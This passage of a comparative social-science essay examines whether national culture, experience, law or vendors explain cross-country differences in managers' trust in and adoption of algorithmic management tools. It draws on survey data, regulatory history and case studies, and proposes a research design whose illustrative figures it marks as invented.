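From 2011 until April 2026, American bank regulators had detailed guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from incorrect or misused models. Under it, staff who had not built a model were to test its assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough standing to get the model changed.

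Under the guidance, banks were also to track the cases in which staff overrode a model and analyse how those decisions turned out. If staff overrode a model often, or if their decisions were consistently better than the model's, it probably needed revision. Of all the mechanisms here, this one came closest to promoting calibrated trust, because it gave banks a reason to collect records showing whether people or the model did better. It also protected managers from blame, since a loan officer could follow a validated model with little fear of criticism, whereas an override would go on record.

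On 17 April 2026 the regulators withdrew the guidance, along with separate 1997 advice on credit-scoring models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes the replacement, which covers many of the same topics but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

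Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. The habits they built up over 15 years may well outlast it. The legal explanation would gain support if American banks stopped validating their models and tracking overrides as carefully over the next few years, but if they kept doing so, that would suggest they had come to do it for their own reasons.

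### Japanese guidance

Japanese ministries often influence companies through informal advice and requests, which companies usually follow even though the law doesn't require it. The government has taken a similar approach to AI. Its 2024 AI Guidelines for Business recommend principles such as safety, fairness and human control, and carry no penalties. Japan's data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22.

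A Japanese manager seems freer to delegate than a German one, but guidance gives the manager no clear rule to cite if a delegated decision goes wrong. The safest course may therefore be to watch what the ministry and other firms in the industry do. That could slow adoption at first and speed it up once leading firms have adopted the technology, much as government endorsement does in Cerar and colleagues' account of tight cultures.

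Binding law still applies. Japanese courts can void a dismissal that lacks objectively reasonable grounds, so an employer could not dismiss someone on the basis of a software score alone. Unions can also bring complaints. In 2024 IBM Japan settled a dispute with a union over an AI tool that helps to set pay, and agreed to disclose the factors the tool uses.

### How well the laws fit the survey

The best evidence for the legal explanation is which monitoring tools European firms adopt. The OECD found that they are less likely to adopt tools that collect location data, health information or the content of calls and emails than tools that record working time, completed tasks or speed. Data protection law restricts the first kind more tightly. Cost or a general dislike of algorithms would not obviously explain the difference.

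Among firms that have algorithmic management, those in Europe monitor conversations less often than those in Japan or the United States. The legal explanation predicts this, because Europe has the strictest data protection rules of the three.

Law is a weaker explanation for the use of software to evaluate workers. For every 100 European firms that monitor workers with software, 52 use it to evaluate them. The figure is 100 in the United States and 34 in Japan, where no law like Article 22 restricts the practice. Japanese firms must have some other reason to avoid it, such as pay systems that reward seniority, and European firms may share some of that reluctance.

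In all six countries, including the United States, fewer firms also adopt tools that sanction poor performance (14% overall) than tools that reward good performance (23%). European law cannot explain a pattern that American firms share. Managers may find it harder to tell an employee that software has recommended a punishment than a bonus.

All four European countries apply the GDPR, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but works councils might. German firms use monitoring software least, at 64%, and French firms most, at 71%. French works councils must be consulted about such software but cannot usually block it, whereas German ones can. If the survey reached about 1,000 managers in each country, a gap of seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small compared with the gap between Germany and the United States, where 90% of firms use such software. Italian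 law also requires an agreement with unions or official permission for many monitoring tools.

The law could also help explain why managers outside the United States ranked staff resistance second only to cost as a reason for not adopting the tools. Where the law gives employees a veto, managers have more reason to worry about their objections. But Japanese managers also ranked it second, and Japanese employees have no such veto. Even without a legal veto, resistance can matter because a firm expects to keep its staff for decades and wants their cooperation.

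The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between employers and staff could all lower the adoption of the more sensitive tools, but it does not choose between these causes. Its survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show what changed after a change in the law.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

People might accept algorithmic decisions more readily if they trust their government to control them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI, includes a 2025 Ipsos poll of the public in 30 countries. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and Indonesia, at 76%. These are the results for the six countries in the OECD survey, next to the share of firms with algorithmic management:

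| | Public trust in government to regulate AI | Firms with algorithmic management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 31% | 90% |
| Japan | 32% | 40% |
| France | 42% | 81% |
| Germany | 49% | 78% |
| Italy | 50% | 76% |
| Spain | 55% | 78% |

The two countries where people trust the government least, both in this table and in the whole poll, have the highest and the lowest adoption. The correlation between trust in government and adoption is 0.30 across all six countries, but −0.93 without Japan. The figures therefore suggest that firms turn to software where people distrust the authorities, as Porter might have expected, only if Japan is left out.

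The figures for trust also depend on the question. A Pew survey, also from 2025, found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos poll. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU was among the highest in Germany and the Netherlands and among the lowest in Greece and Italy, although the same EU rules apply in all four.

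Research on the public suggests that trust in institutions carries over to software. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems themselves. For example, a patient may accept a diagnostic tool because they trust the hospital that chose it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, confidence in institutions and safeguards predicted trust in AI far better than AI literacy did.

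Distrust of people can have the same effect. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. Students who trusted people less chose AI more often. The sample was small and came from one university, and the situations were mostly personal. The students were also acting on their own distrust, whereas Porter's officials were responding to other people's distrust of them.

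The two effects could coexist in one firm. Managers might trust a credit tool because a regulator has examined it, while head office insists on the tool because it doesn't trust the managers. A survey that measured only managers' trust in the tool would miss the second reason.

### Whether law follows culture

Defenders of the cultural view can reply that culture shapes law. Kagan himself traced American litigation partly to a political culture that distrusts concentrated power. Germans may have adopted works councils, and Europeans Article 22, because they already disliked surveillance and automated judgement. In that case, law would only be the means by which culture affects firms.

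EU law is a partial exception, because it applies the same text to countries with very different cultures. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied in both Denmark and Romania since May 2018, regardless of what either country would have chosen. Firms in different member states still adopt different tools, so something besides the text also matters, which could be culture, industry or how strictly national authorities enforce the law.

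Cases in which the law changed first are more informative. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in American employment but did not tell firms how to comply. In *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, Frank Dobbin, John Sutton and colleagues (1993) traced the personnel practices of 279 American organisations over the following decades. They concluded that the law was the main reason formal promotion procedures spread, and that personnel managers had devised these procedures with the courts in mind. Much of American firms' preference for formal ratings, which may look like a cultural trait today, appears to have developed after the law was passed.

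From June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail as soon as the law took effect. A shift in culture could not explain such a sudden change. Over the next few years, however, judges drifted back towards their old habits, and the number of defendants released rose only slightly.

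The judges could return to their old habits because the law let them depart from the default and nobody penalised them for doing so. This is much harder where a firm writes a tool's recommendations into its managers' targets or a regulator inspects overrides.

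## The view that vendors and consultants explain the differences

Many organisations buy their decision software instead of building it, so much of what a manager knows about a tool before using it comes from the vendor, or from consultants and analysts who earn their living in the same market. If vendors promote their products more heavily in some countries, managers in those countries could trust algorithms more, whatever their culture, experience or laws.

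Buyers can't easily check what vendors and consultants tell them. Pollock and Williams, in *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, point out that a firm learns how well business software works only by installing and using it. Firms rarely buy such software, so their staff get little practice at choosing it. They must also guess whether the vendor will still be in business in a few years. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators attributed this largely to models that firms had bought from third parties.

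### Claims about accuracy and bias

Some vendors overstate how accurate their tools are. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado for advertising that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The Commission cited independent tests in which the software was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance.

A large vendor's figures can also overstate how well its model works in a customer's organisation. Epic, which supplies records software to American hospitals, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63.

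A false accuracy figure can mislead even a careful manager. Suppose that, for the same two firms, rejecting a good recommendation costs 1 unit and following a wrong one costs 3. A vendor advertises 95% accuracy for a tool that is right 80% of the time. If the advertised figure were true, Firm A, which follows nearly every recommendation, would lose about 183 units per 1,000 cases and the more selective Firm B would lose 315, so a manager would sensibly copy Firm A. At the true accuracy, Firm A loses 580 and Firm B 360. Copying Firm A would not be automation bias, because the manager had no evidence against the vendor's figure.

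Vendors also make claims about fairness. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the public statements of 18 vendors of software that assesses job applicants. Most mentioned bias, sometimes contrasting their software with human prejudice, but they published little about how they had tested their models. American managers in the OECD survey commonly said that algorithmic tools reduce bias. They may have learned this from vendors, but they may also have seen it happen or be repeating what their lawyers told them.

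These cases prove that vendors exaggerate, but not that they exaggerate more in one country than in another. Nobody seems to have compared how strictly regulators in different countries punish false claims about AI.

### Analysts and consultants

Firms that cannot test a product often pay someone else to compare the vendors. Gartner, the leading industry analyst firm, publishes charts called Magic Quadrants. Each chart plots the vendors in one market by their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", which sorts them into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players.

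Pollock and Williams studied how Gartner makes its charts and found that clients used the Magic Quadrant even though they joked that it might be flawed. Critics also doubted that analysts were independent of the vendors they ranked. Pollock and Williams argue that the chart changes the market it describes, so buyers have to take account of it whether or not they think it is accurate. Buyers may also have a simpler motive, much like that of Porter's distrusted officials. If the software disappoints, a manager can more easily defend having chosen one of Gartner's leaders than an unknown vendor.

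Gartner rejects the charge of partiality, writing in *Magic Quadrant*, a guide on its website, that whether a vendor is a client plays no part in its decisions about coverage. Pollock also has a connection to the industry. *Who's really shaping the digital future?* (2016) describes him as a board member of an association for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts.

Vendor rankings could contribute to national differences in trust if managers in some countries have relied on them for longer. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams trace the business back to a small group of mainly North American firms in the 1970s. The business has since grown into a $6 billion industry with several hundred firms worldwide. American managers may therefore be more used to outside rankings, but these don't measure how often a particular tool is right on a customer's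 own data.

Consultants have a similar role. Pollock and Williams cite research in which IT consultants succeed by influencing what help their clients think they need. A consultant who advises a firm to use AI can often sell it the installation work too, so the advice is hard to separate from the sale.

### Default settings and training

A vendor can raise reliance on a tool without persuading anyone that it is accurate. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued it under competition law, alleging, among other things, that RealPage had made its recommendations easier to accept than to refuse. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically, while a manager who wanted a different rent had to justify it. RealPage's advisers also encouraged landlords to follow the recommendations, according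 to the complaint. RealPage denied breaking the law and agreed to settle in November 2025.

Vendors often train their customers' staff too, and have little commercial reason to emphasise when to ignore the product. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI switched to the AI's advice most often. A short course from a vendor could give managers about that much background. But if a vendor ships the same defaults and the same course to every country, managers should behave more alike across countries.

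### Surveys that vendors pay for

Vendors and consultants also pay for surveys about trust in AI. In June and July 2026 the research company FT Longitude questioned 300 bank executives in 31 countries for Microsoft and SAS, which sells analytics software to banks. SAS announced the results in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). In the best-known result, 63% would accept a "black box", a model whose decisions they could not explain, if it performed better than an explainable one.

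The question is about a black box that performs better, so a yes shows willingness to give up an explanation rather than confidence that the model is accurate. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 79% also gave distrust of data quality as a reason for limiting autonomous decisions, so at least 42% of the executives gave both answers.

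The sponsors had something to sell, and they stressed gaps in governance. Only 18% of banks had fully working controls for AI models, and 42% had no "kill switch" to turn off a model that exceeded its limits. Two weeks before the release, SAS had announced that its AI governance product was available on Microsoft's marketplace, according to a list of its press releases beside SAS (2026), the German version of the release. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a figure wrong, but the figures vary depending on who asks. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, gives a much higher number from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. That number may include banks that lack either a kill switch or failure reporting.

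The IBM Institute for Business Value's *A template for high-impact AI* (2026) favours more delegation to AI. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of AI in 33 "geographies". Three-quarters said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action. Among the leaders whose organisations reported the best results, 96% let AI outputs trigger actions automatically, compared with 40% of the rest. IBM links autonomy to success, but firms may give more authority to tools that already work well, and each executive reported both their organisation's use of autonomy and its results. The leaders with the best results were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect their systems, so the findings do not support delegation without control. Below the full report, IBM advertises more than 75,000 consultants trained in generative AI.

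SAS produced a third survey, the *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), with IDC, one of the analyst firms that Pollock and Williams list alongside Gartner. The survey covers 2,375 IT and business staff and ranks 23 countries and groups of countries.

All of these samples are too small to describe single countries well. The table shows this for a question to which exactly half the managers in every country would say yes. The margin of error is for one country's result. The last column gives the gap, in percentage points, that sampling alone would typically produce between the highest and lowest countries.

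| Survey | People | Countries or groups | Average in each | Margin of error | Gap from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS and Microsoft, banks | 300 | 31 | 10 | ±31 | 63 |
| IBM | 1,667 | 33 | 51 | ±14 | 29 |
| SAS and IDC, several industries | 2,375 | 23 | 103 | ±10 | 19 |
| Gillespie and colleagues, the public | 48,000 | 47 | 1,020 | ±3 | 7 |

With ten bankers per country, even a difference between eight in ten and three in ten would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The bank survey has a margin of error of about five points for its 300 respondents together, but its national samples are too small to show anything useful about Germany or Japan. IBM's survey could detect only large national differences. These margins also assume random samples, and executives who agree to answer a vendor's survey are not a random sample.

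SAS and IDC score each country to two decimal places on a five-point scale, from 2.28 for the United Arab Emirates to 3.76 for Turkey. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, two countries would have to differ by about 0.27 for the gap to be statistically meaningful. The United States, at 3.12, and Germany, at 2.88, differ by only 0.24. The scores also reflect what respondents said about their firms' safeguards, so they do not rank countries by how much their managers trust AI.

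The most revealing part of the SAS and IDC report is how it treats low trust. It sorts organisations by how much they trust AI and how much they have done to make it trustworthy:

| | Low trust | High trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong safeguards | 11%, "underutilized" | 9%, "ideal" |
| Weak safeguards | 45%, "laggards" | 35%, "overreliance" |

SAS calls organisations laggards if they have weak safeguards and distrust their AI, but that distrust may be justified. The table also shows no link between trust and safeguards. Overall, 44% of organisations had high trust and 20% had strong safeguards. If the two were unrelated, 44% of that 20%, or about 9%, would have both. This matches the table exactly, as do the expected figures for the other three cells.

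SAS reports that between 45% and 47% of organisations in every region fell into one of the two mismatched groups. These similar totals don't show that regions are alike, because each combines organisations that trust too much with those that trust too little. A region with 35% overreliance and 11% underuse would have the same total as one with the figures reversed.

The Melbourne and KPMG study is much larger, but it also had a sponsor with a commercial interest. KPMG sells advice on AI, and KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university each paid for part of the research. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team worked independently, and they published their methods and each country's results. They still describe trust in AI as "a significant challenge" because 54% of people are wary of it, although that wariness may be justified.

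### The same message in every country

The main objection to the vendor explanation is that large vendors sell much the same product with much the same message everywhere, and a cause that is the same in every country cannot by itself produce differences between countries. SAS, for example, published the bank survey in the United States on 22 October 2026 and in Germany, in German, on 12 November. Between those dates, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) presented the survey to South African readers under the same headline as SAS's release and with nearly the same opening.

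Defenders of the explanation can reply that vendors' messages reach managers through different channels in different countries. Vendors put more salespeople into some countries than others. Local resellers may add their own claims, or install and explain a product badly. Managers also differ in how much they can learn from sources other than the vendor, such as their own technical staff.

Japan shows that dependence on vendors can go with low adoption of algorithms. In the mid-2010s about 72% of Japan's IT specialists worked for IT companies, compared with about 35% in the United States, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Japanese managers outside the IT industry should therefore depend more on vendors for information. If that made them eager to use algorithms, Japanese firms would adopt more of them, but in the OECD survey they were less than half as likely as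 American firms to have algorithmic management. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of vendors, because Japanese IT companies that earn their money from custom-built systems may have had little reason to push standard packages.

Heavy marketing by vendors could explain why American managers so often say that the tools reduce bias, but it probably doesn't explain why they also report more problems than managers elsewhere.

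There is very little direct evidence for the vendor explanation. No study appears to have tested whether managers trust their tools more in countries where vendors put more effort into selling or supply more of managers' information. The research on analysts and the legal cases show how sellers can influence buyers, but not that this influence differs by country.

### Domestic and foreign vendors

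A vendor's nationality could produce national differences in trust even if the product and the message are identical, because the product is domestic in one country and foreign in all the others. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), Huang, Jia and Pan surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Between February and April 2025, the respondents rated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on five-point scales.

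DeepSeek scored 3.58 on competence and reliability, and ChatGPT scored 3.50. The gap was larger on emotional trust (3.44 to 3.18), which included willingness to share one's feelings with the chatbot. Both gaps depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government and its handling of AI. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 0.19 on competence and 0.43 on emotional trust. Among those with low trust, it led by 0.09 on emotional trust and trailed by 0.02 on competence.

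So people's judgement of what the two products could do differed little, and nationality mattered mostly to how they felt about them. Other features of the study could explain part of these gaps. ChatGPT is not officially available in mainland China, so many people reach it through workarounds, which could have lowered its score on a competence question about technical problems that interrupt work. The questionnaire also put the questions about DeepSeek first. But people who take the trouble to reach ChatGPT probably like it more than most, which would make DeepSeek's lead smaller in the study than in the population.

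The respondents were mostly students and all lived in one country, so the results may not apply to managers or to attitudes to foreign software in other countries. If they did apply, American vendors would gain little from selling at home, because Americans have little trust in their government to regulate AI, and American firms' high adoption would need another explanation.

Managers also have practical reasons to care about a vendor's nationality. A foreign government could demand data from the vendor or restrict its exports, so a bank might think a foreign tool excellent and still refuse to depend on it. Vendors respond to this worry. In autumn 2026, for example, SAS announced that customers could run its software on clouds belonging to the French company OVHcloud and the German provider STACKIT. This changes who holds the data but not how accurate the software is.

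## Studies that can tell the explanations apart

Countries differ in culture, experience, law and suppliers at once, so national averages usually fit several explanations. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by holding some factors constant, for example by studying the same software in two countries, or the same managers before and after a change in the law. It also helps to decide beforehand what each explanation predicts.

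| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National culture | Managers with equal experience of a tool still differ by country | The gap disappears among managers with the same job, tool and experience |
| Experience | Managers in different countries become more alike as they use the tool | The gap stays the same after years of use |
| Law and institutions | Behaviour changes soon after a rule changes, and only in decisions the rule covers | Nothing changes, or decisions outside the rule change just as much |
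| Vendors | Managers differ more by supplier than by country | One supplier's customers differ across countries as much as everyone else does |

### Two newsrooms with the same software

*Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compares a news website in New York with one in Paris. Both used the same software, which showed in real time how many people were reading each article. Angèle Christin, a sociologist, shadowed journalists and editors in both offices between 2011 and 2015. Her book *Metrics at Work* (2020) draws on more than 100 interviews in the two countries.

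In New York, editors made important decisions based on click figures, while staff writers took little notice of them. Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) reports the scholar's explanation that American writers saw clicks as a technical game, separate from their professional identity. In Paris, editors were unsure how far to use the figures, but writers fixated on them as a sign of their influence on public debate, even though the French state subsidises the news media heavily and newsrooms there face less commercial pressure.

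Both newsrooms used the same software, so the vendor explanation cannot account for the difference on its own. The experience explanation is also weak, since both had the figures for years. Møller Hartley (2020), in a review also called *Metrics at work*, saw more continuity than change in Christin's account.

The cultural explanation fits best, but only if culture means each country's traditions of journalism. Hofstede scored France well above the United States on power distance, yet Møller Hartley describes the Paris newsroom as less hierarchical than the American one. The comparison rests on one main newsroom per country, so any difference between the two organisations could look like a difference between nations.

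The result also depends on who is surveyed. A survey of editors, who are the managers in these newsrooms, would have ranked the Americans as more reliant on the figures, while a survey of writers would probably have ranked the French as more reliant. Neither survey could have shown which newsroom relied on the software by the right amount, because the software only counted readers and made no recommendations.

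### Call centres in Germany and Norway

Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady studied how employees' representatives responded to algorithmic management in the call centres of two similar telecommunications companies, one German and one Norwegian. Greco (2023) summarises their findings in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*.

In the German company, the works council used its legal right to a say over monitoring technology to negotiate rules. Management agreed to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out its digitalisation plans for the next two years. It also agreed to use AI to improve the working environment while protecting workers' privacy.

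The Norwegian company's management introduced AI software that increased surveillance, and a video system that could record workers' screens. When talks failed, the union went to Norway's data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. According to Doellgast, the ruling gave the union the leverage to bring management back to negotiations.

The Norwegian case supports the legal explanation, because the company, its managers and the national culture were the same before and after the ruling. But it is a single dispute, and the authority was enforcing existing law, so the case shows the effect of enforcement more than of a new rule. It is also weak evidence about trust, because the law limited what the organisation could do with the software whatever its managers believed. They presumably thought well enough of the software to install it, and a ruling about privacy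 gave them no reason to think it less accurate.

Germany and Norway both apply the GDPR, so its text cannot explain why employees' representatives took such different routes. Doellgast points to a trade-off, in that Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, while many German workers have a weak works council or no collective agreement. Because representation varies within Germany, comparing firms there could test whether works councils matter. If they do, firms with a council should use monitoring software differently from similar firms without one, even though all of their managers share a national culture.

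### Warehouses and hospitals in four countries

The European Commission and the International Labour Organization commissioned a broader comparison. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) covers logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, India and South Africa. Research teams interviewed managers, technical staff and workers at 11 establishments, five in Italy and France and six in India and South Africa.

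The sharpest contrasts were in logistics. South African delivery drivers had to complete half of their day's deliveries by 11 a.m., and drivers and clerks faced threats of dismissal if they missed their targets. An Indian company tracked how many items each warehouse worker picked per hour, rewarded the best and sent those below a minimum for retraining. In an Italian warehouse with robots, a manager said managers judged staff by what they saw rather than by the software's data.

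Rani and colleagues conclude that institutions and regulation explain at least part of the contrast, and also mention trade unions and public ownership. Their evidence for Italy is weak because supervisors sat in on some interviews and the companies agreed the list of interviewees in advance. Even so, one worker in the Italian warehouse mentioned a daily target, and another said that the software's data could influence who received a permanent contract. Rani and colleagues therefore call their findings on job quality in Italian and French logistics inconclusive. Rajora (2025) omits this caution in *Algorithmic management of work led to decline in job quality*, a news article on a later ILO report, and says that the study found no significant negative effects in France and Italy.

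Law also poorly explains the contrast between India and South Africa. South Africa had a comprehensive data protection law in force during the fieldwork, while India did not pass one until August 2023, after the interviews. If law explained the difference, monitoring should have been harsher in India, but Rani and colleagues found clearer evidence of surveillance and damage to working conditions in South Africa. French law did not prevent every abuse either. The French data protection authority had received complaints from logistics employees whose supervisors commented on Monday on what they had done at the weekend.

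Wages may matter as much as any of the four explanations. An Indian entrepreneur who builds warehouse robots told the researchers that where labour is cheap, the only algorithm that works is to add more people. The Indian company's software could also draw up shifts automatically, but the company often left this to its managers. Low trust could explain this, but so could managers who know their staff and cost little to employ.

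The comparison does not hold the tool constant either. Rani and colleagues describe the technologies in the four countries as very different, and one of the Italian companies was still testing its system. They focused on how the tools affected workers, so the study gives only indirect evidence on how much managers trusted the tools.

### One employer in several countries

Studying one multinational keeps the employer the same and often the software too. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, followed a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced a generative AI system to answer staff questions about personnel matters. The old search system remained available. They analysed search logs from Egypt, the Netherlands, Pakistan, the Philippines, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten.

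Whether employees adopted the new system depended on their role, their language and how long they had worked at the organisation. It suited office workers who were confident with computers and knew the organisation well. Two subsidiaries could therefore use it at very different rates just because one had a smaller share of office workers, and a researcher who knew only the national averages might mistake this for a cultural difference.

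The same software was not equally good everywhere, because it wrote an answer only when the company's documents contained enough material and otherwise just listed search results. Employees in a country with few local documents would have had a worse tool and would have been right to rely on it less.

Ali and colleagues also found that people's existing skill at searching with AI affected adoption, which partly supports the experience explanation. But their logs for the new system cover only two weeks, which is too short to show whether national differences shrink with use. The survey covered six other countries, so they could not compare employees' stated trust with their use of the system in the same country. They do not treat their data as comparable national samples.

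Employees' stated trust also did not closely match their preferences. Fourteen of the 25 employees preferred the new system and three preferred the old one, although the average trust scores were close, at 3.92 and 3.72 out of 5. The helpfulness scores differed more, at 3.76 and 3.12.

Zara's pricing software allows a comparison over time, because Zara changed what managers saw on the screen after introducing it. Zara first displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimate that the two changes together raised franchise managers' acceptance of recommended prices by 9.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of the original gap between them and the managers of Zara's own shops. Clearer feedback can therefore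 change reliance without any change in national culture.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

Firms in the same country can differ as much as firms in different countries. *Computer in command* (2024), a survey by the European think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, covered more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Algorithmic management was associated with lower trust between employees and management, but the association was much weaker where employees had influence and managers were open about their decisions. The data are self-reported, and workers who like their employer may rate everything about it favourably. Still, the pattern is a reason to measure differences between firms before explaining differences between countries.

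Variance decomposition does this. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is, as the average squared distance from the mean. If researchers survey several managers in each of several firms, they can split it into three parts:

total variance = variance between countries + variance between firms in the same country + variance between managers in the same firm

Suppose researchers measure managers' trust in a tool from 0 to 100 and find these averages in six firms:

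| | Three firms' averages | Country average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country X | 50, 60, 70 | 60 |
| Country Y | 40, 50, 60 | 50 |

The overall average is 55. Each country is 5 points away from it, so the variance between countries is 5², or 25. Within each country, one firm is 10 points below the national average, one is equal to it and one is 10 points above, so the variance between firms is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. Country therefore accounts for 25 of the total variance of 92, or 27%. If managers within each firm also differ, with a variance of 100, country's share falls to 13%.

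Even these shares are too high, because two groups of three firms would usually have different averages by chance. The standard correction reduces the 27% to about 14%. With so few firms, a gap of 10 points between the countries could easily be due to which firms happened to take part.

If country accounted for a large share of the variation in managers' trust, that alone would not be evidence for culture over law or experience, which also vary between countries. Researchers can recalculate the share after adjusting for each manager's experience with the tool. If the variance between countries fell from 25 to 5 among managers who had used the tool equally long, differences in experience could account for 80% of it. Culture, law or something else would have to explain the rest.

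To test the vendor explanation, researchers would classify managers by software supplier as well as by country. They could study firms whose vendors built algorithmic management into business software the firms already had. A report on European service industries from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes much of the spread of algorithmic management to this practice. A firm that chose its payroll system years ago probably did not choose it for its algorithms, so differences in trust between suppliers' customers would be less likely to reflect how much they trusted algorithms beforehand.

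In a rough calculation from the OECD figures, with the six countries weighted equally, country accounts for about 13% of the variance in whether a firm uses any algorithmic management. Without Japan, it accounts for less than 2%. For software that evaluates workers, country accounts for about a quarter of the variance across all six countries. So most of the variation in adoption is between firms in the same country, even though the national averages look far apart.

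These shares measure whether firms have the tools, and managers' trust in the tools may vary by more or by less. The closest estimates for attitudes are for the pilots and for the public's fear of AI, where nationality accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation. A similar estimate for managers would require their individual answers to the OECD's questions. If the survey reached only one manager per firm, even those answers could not separate differences between firms from differences between managers.

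Surveying more respondents does not make up for having few countries. With six countries, the true variance between countries could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, even if researchers measured each national average perfectly. With 30 countries, the range would narrow to 0.6 to 1.8 times. A survey of six countries can therefore show that firms matter, but it can't precisely measure how much countries matter.

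### A design that would settle more

The most informative study would follow managers who use the same tool in matched firms in several countries, before and after a change in the law. Researchers would first test the tool's accuracy on each country's own cases, so that they could tell where managers are right to be cautious because the tool works badly. For every decision, they would record everything needed to test calibration, including the correct answer.

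Some researchers have begun to follow people over time. Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, note that most studies measure people only once, and propose three rounds of questions over five months in universities and businesses. Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, present the first wave of a multinational pilot. Five months could show whether attitudes converge early, but a study that short would rarely span a change in the law. The proposed design also lets people join and leave between rounds. If sceptics dropped out, average trust would rise even if nobody had changed their mind, so it is better to follow the same managers throughout.

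Britain offers a suitable legal change. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions that Britain had kept from the GDPR, while Ireland still applies the EU's Article 22. Managers in both countries work mainly in English, so translation would not distort their answers. Article 22 also protects people and not companies, so a loan to a limited company falls outside it. Researchers could compare the two kinds of loan, ideally with several other EU countries alongside Ireland. The results might look like these invented figures:

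| Share of recommendations that managers follow | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, loans to consumers | 70% | 82% |
| Britain, loans to companies | 70% | 75% |
| Ireland, loans to consumers | 60% | 65% |
| Ireland, loans to companies | 62% | 66% |

In this example, reliance rises by four or five points even where the law has not changed, which growing experience could explain. British reliance on recommendations about consumers rises by seven points more than on those about companies, compared with one point more in Ireland. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these:

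(12 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 6 percentage points

Comparing the two kinds of loan helps keep other events from distorting the result. If a recession made British managers more cautious about every loan, it would affect both figures for Britain, and the effect would largely cancel out. The effect of a recession that hurt only consumers would not cancel out, so researchers would also need to check whether the quality of applications had changed.

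The gap on company loans, which this law does not cover, was eight points before the change and nine after it. If the experience explanation is right, such a gap should close as managers use the tool. A gap that persisted among managers with equal experience would fit the cultural explanation, but researchers would still have to rule out other lasting differences, such as banking rules or lenders' profit margins.

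The record of correct answers would show whether the law had improved decisions. If the extra recommendations that British managers followed were mostly right, the old rule had been causing needless overrides, but if they were mostly wrong, it had been protecting borrowers from managers' automation bias.

A study that uses the same tool in every country cannot measure the vendor's influence, so that would need a separate experiment. Researchers could give a random half of the firms in each country the vendor's training and accuracy claims, and give the other half error rates measured on local cases. If managers' reliance on the tool differed more between the two halves than between countries, the information they receive would matter more than where they work.

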